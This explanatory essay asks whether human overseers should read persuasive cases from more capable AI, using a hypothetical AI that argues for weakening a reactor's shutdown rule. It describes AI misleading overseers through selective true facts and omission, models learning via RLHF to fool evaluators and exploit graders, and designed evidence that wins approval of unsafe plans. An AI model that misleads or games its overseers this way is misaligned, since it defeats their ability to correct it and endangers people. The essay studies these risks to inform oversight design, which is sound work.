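# Should human overseers refuse to read persuasive content from more capable AI?

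## The overseer's problem and the options for handling an AI's arguments

An overseer is a person who decides whether an AI system's work goes ahead, earns a reward in training, or stops. Overseers often depend on the AI's own written account of what it did and why. If the AI argues better than the overseer, that account may inform or mislead them, which raises the question of whether they should read it at all.

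Suppose a chemical plant has an automatic system that stops a reactor if any one of three pressure sensors reads too high. This halts production every couple of months, usually for nothing. An AI that maintains the plant's software proposes stopping the reactor only when at least two sensors read too high. It has rewritten the control code, run several thousand simulations and attached a ten-page case for the change. The plant's safety manager must approve or reject the proposal, but could not have written the code and has no practical way to redo the simulations. Wrongly rejecting the change would let the needless shutdowns continue, while wrongly approving it could lead to an explosion.

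### Why overseers read what the AI writes

The manager could check the change from scratch without reading the ten pages, but that would take the skills the plant brought in the AI to supply. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) require an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which a weaker judge that people trust, human or machine, evaluates a powerful model that nobody yet has grounds to trust.

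The volume of AI output adds to the difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do AI research, found no literature on how to scale human oversight to large amounts of output, such as code and experiments. The ten pages therefore look appealing, because an hour of reading takes the place of months of work. A good case also points the reader to the parts most worth checking.

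Human judgement is also used to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method as central to language models' move from academic experiments to general-purpose technology. People have to read arguments to rate them, so a developer who let no one read AI arguments would have to get that part of the training signal elsewhere. And if the developer of the plant's AI collects approvals as feedback, the manager's approval also rewards whatever in the ten pages led to it.

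Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without getting better at the task its designers had in mind. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes only that score. They trained small language models with standard RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then paid people to judge the outputs within three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Approval went up, by 14.3 percentage points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programs. The trained models had cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and had written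 faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run. These models were very small by 2026 standards, and a manager with a week to spend on ten pages would probably do better than someone with three minutes, though few overseers get a week.

Automatic graders have the same weakness. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers before training and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The model produced only 320 answers during training. At the start, 56.2% of the accepted answers already exploited the flaw, so the experiment shows how fast training can spread an exploit but not how a model would find one.

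A model may also come to track what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones. The paper also found that successive versions of an OpenAI model, from a training run without safety training, became more likely to side with the grader against users and developers. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

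This can happen even if the AI doesn't set out to deceive the safety manager. If past approvals went to confident, orderly cases full of supporting figures, training will tend to produce an AI that writes such cases, including for unsafe changes.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the true argument that misleads

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction, contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these withstand the reader's scrutiny.

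The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to apply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it contentious in practice and lists help in evading oversight among the possible harms of manipulative AI content. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three rough groups, on which manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, tricks the person into a faulty belief or attitude, or applies pressure short of coercion. For an overseer reading a technical document, trickery is the main worry, since it can work on someone who is reasoning carefully. The entry also includes the philosopher Moti Gorin's view that manipulation need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

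For example, on page one of its case for changing the shutdown system, the AI reports that eleven of the plant's last twelve emergency shutdowns were false alarms, each from a single faulty sensor. This is true and relevant, and it is probably the best reason to require two sensors to agree. But suppose two of the three sensors read the pressure through the same narrow pipe, so that one blockage would freeze both at a normal reading. The third sensor could still stop the reactor under the old rule, but not under the new one, because no other sensor would agree with it. If the AI knows about the shared pipe and leaves it out, its ten pages contain no false sentence and still lead a careful reader to approve a dangerous change.

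Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. In the paper's simulated shop, training from human feedback made paltering 57.8% more frequent and nearly doubled the harm it did to buyers' decisions. The trained models were less likely to report the information they had about the products, though they were not much more confused about it.

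Even a sincere arguer can manipulate by omission. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a persuader who believes the conclusion and gives sound arguments for it, but withholds one true fact for fear it would mislead the listener. Breakey concludes that "argument can manipulate" if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. An AI would fit this description if it left out the blocked pipe because it rated the possibility too unlikely to matter and didn't want to alarm the manager.

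Breakey does not extend the charge to a persuader who only puts the strongest points first or frames the argument around them. That may be right as ethics, but an overseer also has to worry about framing. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model of debate (a method in which two AIs argue opposing answers before a less capable judge) that an AI that can choose among acceptable claims can shape what the overseer learns, even when the verdict is correct. The manager might correctly approve some other change but come away thinking that pressure alarms are mostly meaningless, which would then influence the next decision.

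*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the arrangement of true statements can mislead a reader. The system it tested selected true fragments of news and ordered them into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. In one feed, posts placed a police officer near the beginning of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported the officer's death. All five AI readers accepted that the officer had been the first victim, which nothing in the posts established. Across 1,090 such rumours, twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, readers accepted the claim 77.0% of the time when the full procedure produced the posts, against 26.8% when a single model produced them from one prompt. The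 readers were language models, so the percentages do not carry over to people, but neither a person nor a model would have detected the manipulation by checking whether each sentence was true.

The evidence suggests that manipulation has no recognisable style that an overseer could learn to skip. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites findings that language models persuade mainly by delivering large amounts of relevant evidence, and raises the possibility that claims which only look like facts may be just as persuasive. The passages most likely to mislead an overseer may therefore look just like the most informative ones. In some experiments, language models are already more persuasive than political consultants.

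### The options, from strictest to most open

Between leaving the ten pages shut and simply reading them lie several intermediate arrangements.

1. Refuse to read. The overseer follows a rule, set in advance, against reading the AI's arguments on a given matter; this blocks all manipulation through the text and throws away every useful fact in it.
2. Accept only short answers from a fixed set, such as yes, no or a number. An AI has almost no room for selection or framing in a single word, but the manager will hear about the shared pipe only after thinking to ask whether any sensors share a part.
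3. Read a filtered version, which a person, program or model has rewritten, shortened or cut. Filtering can strip out flattery, pressure and padding, at the risk of dropping the one line that mattered, and a slanted choice of true facts may pass straight through it.
4. Let another model judge. The argument then never reaches a human with human weaknesses, but the judging model has weaknesses of its own, and in the experiment by Hu and colleagues a model that reviewed the readers' reports alongside the original posts still accepted more than half of the unsupported claims.
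5. Read opposing cases. An AI with the job of attacking the proposal has every incentive to bring up the shared pipe, which guards against omission, though the manager now faces two skilled persuaders and has to work out which of them is right.
6. Read the full text with labels or warnings. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), for instance, a separate model advises the reader during a conversation with a persuasive AI and has no power to block its messages; no information goes missing, and the reader still has to resist what they read.
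7. Read freely. The overseer loses nothing that is in the text and has no protection beyond their own judgement.

Refusal, short answers, filtering and a model judge are all forms of quarantine, which keeps an AI's arguments away from the person who decides, either entirely or until something else has processed them. Overseers have little practical experience to learn from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence for methods such as debate comes largely from experiments and theory.

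Now suppose the AI left nothing out, and page seven of its case describes the shared pipe. A manager who refuses to read avoids the slant of page one but also misses the description of the pipe. A manager who reads a one-paragraph summary may learn about the eleven false alarms but not the pipe, which is the worst combination available. An overseer comparing the options therefore needs to know how much manipulation each one removes and how much decisive information it loses, meaning facts in the text that would change the right decision.

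Refusing to read the text removes all of its manipulation, and reading it freely loses none of its information, so it is easy to do well on one question alone. How much information is lost also depends on what the overseer can find out by other means. If the plant's own drawings show the pipe and the manager is going to look at them anyway, the manager loses much less information by not reading the ten pages.

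## A worked model of when not reading gives better decisions

Refusing to read goes against the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the result in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Anyone who argues for refusal has to say which of the proof's assumptions fails when an overseer reads a more capable AI's case.

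### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

Suppose the chemical plant's safety manager can decide on the AI's proposal now or read the ten pages first. Deciding now means picking one action to cover every text the AI might have written. Reading first lets the manager pick the best action for each text, and the action they would have taken unread is always still available. So the average result can't be lower, and it is higher if at least one possible text would change the decision. Write P(s, t) for the probability that the plan's true condition is s and the text is t, and u(a, s) for the value of action a in condition s. Then

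Σₜ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, t) u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₜ Σₛ P(s, t) u(a, s)

where the left side is the value of reading first and the right side the value of deciding now. An unlucky text can still mislead an ideal reader. The inequality concerns the average over all the texts that might turn up, as the reader judges it beforehand.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information in a similar way. If someone can produce source B from source A by deleting parts or adding noise, every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with A, whatever is at stake. A summary made only from the ten pages is like source B, so an ideal reader would choose it over the full text only to save time.

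Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out what Good's proof requires. The reader must choose the option with the highest expected value and update by conditionalisation, meaning their new confidence in a claim equals the probability they previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence was true. They must lose no money, time or opportunity by looking, and looking must not affect the events on which success depends. The reader must also know in advance that they will update correctly, which an overseer can't assume if they expect a skilled arguer to talk them into things.

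Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who updates correctly. Their example is an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of 60 positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, an observer who looks can narrow it down only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer concludes that the position is probably even when it is odd. At every even position, the observer makes the opposite mistake. Someone offered bets on odd and even at 60 cents to win a dollar would buy the losing bet every time after looking, and would do better not to look. The example depends on the observer being unable to tell exactly what evidence they have received, which some philosophers dispute. But a reader of a persuasive text may have a similar problem, since people can't easily tell how much of their new confidence came from the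 facts and how much from the presentation.

Wheeler reports a common view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, refusal is not an exception either, because a less reliable judgement would be the manager's cost of reading the ten pages.

### A plan that may be unsafe

Suppose four in five of the AI's plans are safe. Approving a safe plan is worth 1, approving an unsafe one is worth −10, and rejecting any plan is worth 0. Approving without reading would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so a manager who doesn't read rejects the plan and gets 0.

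Let h be the chance that the AI's case convinces the manager when the plan is safe, and q the chance that it does so when the plan is unsafe. A manager who approves whenever they feel convinced gets, on average,

0.8 × h × 1 − 0.2 × q × 10 = 0.8h − 2q.

With h = 0.9, reading beats refusing only if q is below 0.36, so the manager could approve a third of the unsafe plans and still do better by reading. If an unsafe plan causes a loss of 100, which is closer to the case of an explosion, the average becomes 0.8h − 20q and q has to stay below 0.036. More generally, for reading to be better, a manager who has read the AI's case must be more than 2.5 times as likely to approve a safe plan as an unsafe one when the loss is 10, and more than 25 times as likely when it is 100.

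Training can change q enough to affect whether reading helps. If q rose by the 24.1 points that Wen and colleagues found on reading-comprehension questions, a manager would go from q = 0.15, where reading gives better decisions at a loss of 10, to q = 0.39, where it doesn't.

A plant could try to measure q by having the AI argue for plans that its engineers already know to be unsafe. The manager would need to reject seven out of seven such plans to be 95% confident that q is below 0.36, and 82 out of 82 to be equally confident that it is below 0.036. Both figures assume that the AI argues as well in the trials as it would outside them, but an AI that recognised a trial might argue less well.

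### Discounting what one has read

Now suppose the manager knows that q is 0.5. They can work out that a plan with a convincing case is safe with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10), or about 88%, but approval is worthwhile only above 10/11, or about 91%. The manager should therefore reject the plan, however convinced they feel, and will get 0, the same as if they had refused to read. If q were 0.2, they should approve, for an average gain of 0.32. A reader who knows q and acts on it gets at least the larger of 0 and 0.8h − 2q, so they are never worse off for reading. Refusing to read gives better decisions only where people can't discount what they have read, either because they don't know q or because they know it but can't act against their own conviction. Jurors, for instance, have trouble disregarding evidence they have already heard.

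Uncertainty about q doesn't by itself make reading a worse choice for a careful reader, because the average result depends only on the mean of the possible values. A manager might think the AI is probably fairly honest (q = 0.1) but see a 30% chance that it could talk them into anything (q = 1). The mean is then 0.37, just over the threshold, so even someone who feels sure the AI is usually honest may do better not to read.

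A true but partial report can leave its reader worse off than reading nothing. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, gives an example about a bet that also applies to the plant. Suppose a plan has no fault with probability 3/7, a sensor fault with probability 2/7 and a valve fault with probability 2/7. Approving it gains 1 if there is no fault and loses 1 otherwise. An honest report clears whichever parts are sound. If the sensors are faulty, the report clears only the valve. The manager takes this at face value, compares the 3/7 chance of no fault with the 2/7 chance of a sensor fault, and approves. The same happens with the parts reversed if the valve is faulty. The manager therefore approves every plan and loses 1/7 on average, while a manager who read nothing would see a 4/7 chance of a fault and reject. An ideal reader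 would have asked why the report cleared only one part and realized that the other was faulty.

Some lapses are harmless in Geanakoplos's analysis. A reader who reacts to an alarm but concludes nothing from its absence still does at least as well as one who never hears alarms. Partial reports do harm in the plant example because each one removes one of the reasons for rejecting, and the reader does not realize what the omission means.

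### Adding a filter

If the loss is again 10, a manager who reads the whole text with h = 0.9 and q = 0.3 averages 0.12. A filter that removes the AI's slant but also some useful detail might give h = 0.7 and q = 0.1. The average then triples to 0.36, even though the manager turns down more safe plans. A cruder filter with h = 0.3 and q = 0.1 averages only 0.04, which is worse than reading everything, even though it blocks as much manipulation as the first filter.

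Cutting q from 0.3 to 0.1 gains 0.4, which offsets a fall in h from 0.9 to 0.4. If h falls below 0.4, the manager does better with the full text, and if it falls below 0.25, the filtered version is worse than reading nothing. To compare filters, a developer would therefore have to measure both how often people approve sound plans after filtering and how often they approve bad ones.

By Blackwell's result, no filter could beat the full text for an ideal reader, so the gain from 0.12 to 0.36 comes entirely from the manager not being one. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) reaches a related conclusion in a model with a well-meaning data provider, a biased narrator who interprets the data, and a reader who believes whichever interpretation fits the data best. Giving the reader all the data can backfire in this model, because more precise data can also give the narrator more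 to misinterpret.

### When an unread plan goes ahead

So far the manager has rejected any plan they haven't read. Suppose instead that approving an unsafe plan causes a loss of only 2, as it might for a change to the maintenance schedule. Approving everything unread then averages 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so approving by default makes sense. If the manager refuses to read, they miss any warnings, including those in the AI's own case for the plan, and an AI that wants its plan approved gets approval anyway.

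When the default is approval, reading helps if it leads the manager to stop the right plans. A manager who heeds nine in ten real warnings still approves a tenth of the unsafe plans, for an average loss of 0.04. If they also heed a share f of the false warnings about safe plans, they get 0.8(1 − f) − 0.04, which is more than 0.4 as long as f is below 0.45. So even a fairly gullible manager gains by reading warnings. An AI could exploit this to block good plans with false alarms, but the alarms would have to succeed nearly half the time before the manager would do better by ignoring warnings.

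The best arrangement changes with the stakes even if the manager's h and q stay the same:

| Arrangement | h | q | Unsafe plan costs 2 | Costs 10 | Costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide unread | – | – | 0.40 (approve) | 0 (reject) | 0 (reject) |
| Read the full text | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | −5.28 |
| Better filter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.36 | −1.44 |
| Cruder filter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.76 |

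With these figures, full reading is best for losses between about 0.6 and 4, the better filter between 4 and 28, and refusal above 28. People probably read more carefully when more is at stake, which would lower q and move those boundaries up. An AI that argues harder for the plans it cares most about would move them down.

### An AI that designs the evidence

The model treats h and q as fixed, though a capable AI can choose what evidence to produce. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how far someone can influence a perfectly rational audience by designing the evidence it sees. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite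 knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Half the people convicted are innocent, and the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if the judge had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone.

The same method works on the plant's manager, who needs to be at least 10/11 sure that a plan is safe before approving it. The AI's best choice is tests that all safe plans and 40% of unsafe plans pass (h = 1 and q = 0.4). The manager approves 88% of plans and gains 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. So for an ideal reader, reading evidence that an AI has designed purely to win approval may be no better than refusing to read it, but it is no worse.

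A manager who can set rules in advance does better. Suppose the manager refuses to look at any proposal unless its tests would catch 90% of unsafe plans. An AI that wants approvals will meet this standard, because it then gets 82% of its plans approved and would otherwise get none. The manager now averages 0.6. The threat of refusal improves the evidence, but it works only if the manager can check that the tests meet the standard.

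Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience sees how the sender designed the evidence and that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. They note that law or custom comes close to ensuring this in some settings, such as prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused and the public registration of clinical trials. An AI that runs several thousand simulations and picks which to describe has no such constraint unless someone else keeps the logs. Their model also limits how far persuasion can move a rational audience, which for the plant means at most 88% approval. That limit doesn't protect a human reader who makes mistakes. If the manager believes q is 0.4 when it is really 0.5, they lose 0.2 per plan, because the AI's design left them no margin for error.

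An AI may interpret the facts as well as supply them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer explanations of data that the audience already has. The audience prefers explanations that fit the data well, so it can be badly misled even after hearing the true explanation, if that one fits poorly. In the plant's records, an explanation based on one faulty sensor at a time might fit eleven false alarms better than the truth, which could involve a lot of chance.

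Splitting the case into stages can help the persuader too. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses people who neglect base rates, giving too little weight at each step to what they believed before. Their beliefs drift towards 50% even when a message contains no information. If someone takes the square root of their prior odds at each step, an empty first message moves a 30% belief to about 40%, leaving the persuader less to do. The manager's 80% belief that a plan is safe would drift down, so extra stages would hurt the AI in that case. They would help an AI whose overseer starts out doubtful, which gives such an overseer a reason to read the whole case in one document instead of having a long conversation.

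### Treating silence as bad news

Overseers might also protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything the AI leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the idea with a seller of apples who is not allowed to lie about how many are in a box. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly proves that a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them will disclose everything relevant if buyers are sceptical enough.

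A manager could apply this by rejecting any case that doesn't state which parts the three sensors share. The AI would then have to describe the narrow pipe or lose the approval. But this works only if the manager knows to ask about shared parts. Geanakoplos notes that people often fail to notice when nothing happens, and cites the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did nothing in the night. A stronger arguer is likely to know of dangers that the overseer has never thought of, and the overseer won't be suspicious when its case leaves them out.

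Milgrom's result also requires that buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." This is hard when an AI has thousands of simulation results, and its silence on a point may only mean that it didn't know. Limited attention weakens disclosure further. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a certain number of facts, the salesman may report the most favourable ones up to that number. A rational buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported, but a manager who has just read ten pages of good news may not make that adjustment.

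Some information is too difficult to convey. Grossman's example is a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years of medical training to explain, while "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to say but hard to verify. Much of what a more capable AI knows about a plan could be just as hard to explain. Grossman suggests warranties for such cases, where the seller promises to pay if something observable goes wrong. The AI's developer could offer one for a faulty maintenance schedule, but avoiding an explosion is much better than being compensated for one.

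According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, giving the receiver better independent information leads senders to reveal less in some disclosure games, and the receiver can end up worse off. A manager who is known to check the plant's drawings might therefore get a less complete account from the AI, though the drawings will often be more useful than what the AI then leaves out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who resolves to ignore the salesman, which leaves the salesman no reason to say anything informative. Milgrom dismisses this outcome as unreasonable because a buyer who received a precise and relevant report would want to use it. An overseer can keep such a resolution by adopting a refusal rule in advance and having someone else enforce it. In Milgrom's model this would be a mistake, since the buyer would give up full disclosure and gain nothing. But a manager who can't verify the report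 or discount its slant wouldn't get full disclosure by reading it, so refusing to read doesn't give that up.

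## Contests between AI and expert human persuaders

The risk of reading the ten pages depends partly on how well the AI argues compared with the engineers and contractors whose cases the safety manager usually judges. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and they registered their plans before collecting data. Earlier studies had usually compared AI with online crowd workers, but the human persuaders in this one included world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

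### Debaters, canvassers and crowd workers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

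The first experiment tested ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment tested canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

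In the second experiment, the debaters tried again after two four-hour coaching sessions with a purpose-built tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see the instructions it had been given. It also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

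The table shows how many points each group moved people's ratings on the 100-point scale, relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

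In the first two experiments, even the best individual human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

The fourth experiment measured money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. (Summaries of the first version of the paper, such as Clark's in *Import AI 462*, put the AI's lead at 10.8 pence instead of 14.7.)

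Approving a plan is an act, so results on behaviour are closer to an overseer's situation than results on opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that work, note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information do less to get people to act. An AI that shifts the manager's opinion of a plan may therefore have less effect on whether the manager approves it.

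### When the AI had to write at human length and speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words at a time and took a minute and a half. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's advantage, the researchers added a condition to the second experiment in which the AI wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

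The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for this number, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on argument strength and how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied, and much less from charm or psychological skill.

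The experiment doesn't show why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two would be reasonable ways to respond to true information, while the third is a weakness that an AI could exploit by padding. The constraint also changed both length and speed, so either could have mattered. If people were persuaded partly because long messages arrived too fast for them to think of objections, a manager who has an afternoon to read a document already has some protection.

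A limit on length looks like a weaker safeguard than the fall in the AI's lead from 4.1 to zero suggests. The AI no longer outperformed some of the best human debaters in the world, but it still moved people by almost 10 points. Cutting its messages by four-fifths reduced its effect by less than a third. The AI also still chooses what to include, so the plant's AI could keep the eleven false alarms and leave out the shared pipe.

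The better reason for a limit may be that a shorter case is easier to check. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, the manager would need over six hours to check 37 claims but only two hours to check 12, which would fit in an afternoon.

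### Making a model more persuasive

The instruction to rely on information came from an earlier study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers compared several ways of making the models more persuasive.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points. A plant that measured how often its AI could win approval for unsafe plans would therefore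 need to repeat the test after each update, even if the new version seemed no more capable.

Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the most effective method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Models that had already been through a leading company's training gained only about 0.6 points on average. A developer that trains an AI on overseers' approvals may also be training it to persuade them, without intending to.

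Changing the prompt took fewer resources and raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the other person's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. According to *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), the London School of Economics' summary of the research, the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Perhaps a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of accurate ones. This loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, since in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate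 on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

A model can be persuasive even when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially shift beliefs in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. An overseer who controls the AI's instructions can easily take this precaution, but it depends on the AI following them, and it does little to stop the AI from misleading people by selecting which true facts to present.

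### Why elections show little sign of it

Several writers have found little evidence of AI's influence in politics, though it should be easy to find if AI is this persuasive. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts the experimental results but calls the set-ups contrived and points out that the charity donations were fractions of a pound. Linch's best guess is that AI's broader persuasive ability, including building relationships and shaping public opinion, lies between that of an average person and an average professional.

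Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversation, because many things affect an election and an AI-generated video can't answer objections as a chatbot can. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more relevant. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied.

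Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, an article in Transformer, explains results like this by arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that this limits AI's influence. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran an ad on Meta that offered people a dollar to have a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Second-hand accounts say that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to talk politics with an AI, but the other 8,000 or so didn't hear an AI's arguments and resist them, and most had probably just scrolled past the ad.

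The same researchers found that people who did talk to a chatbot changed their views about as much as people who watched a campaign video. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that the chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Sceptics and enthusiasts therefore disagree less than it might seem, because AI can be very persuasive when people pay attention to it, and most of the time voters are not paying attention.

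In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in one experiment. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, and the single conversation changed them by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

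### An overseer is paid to read

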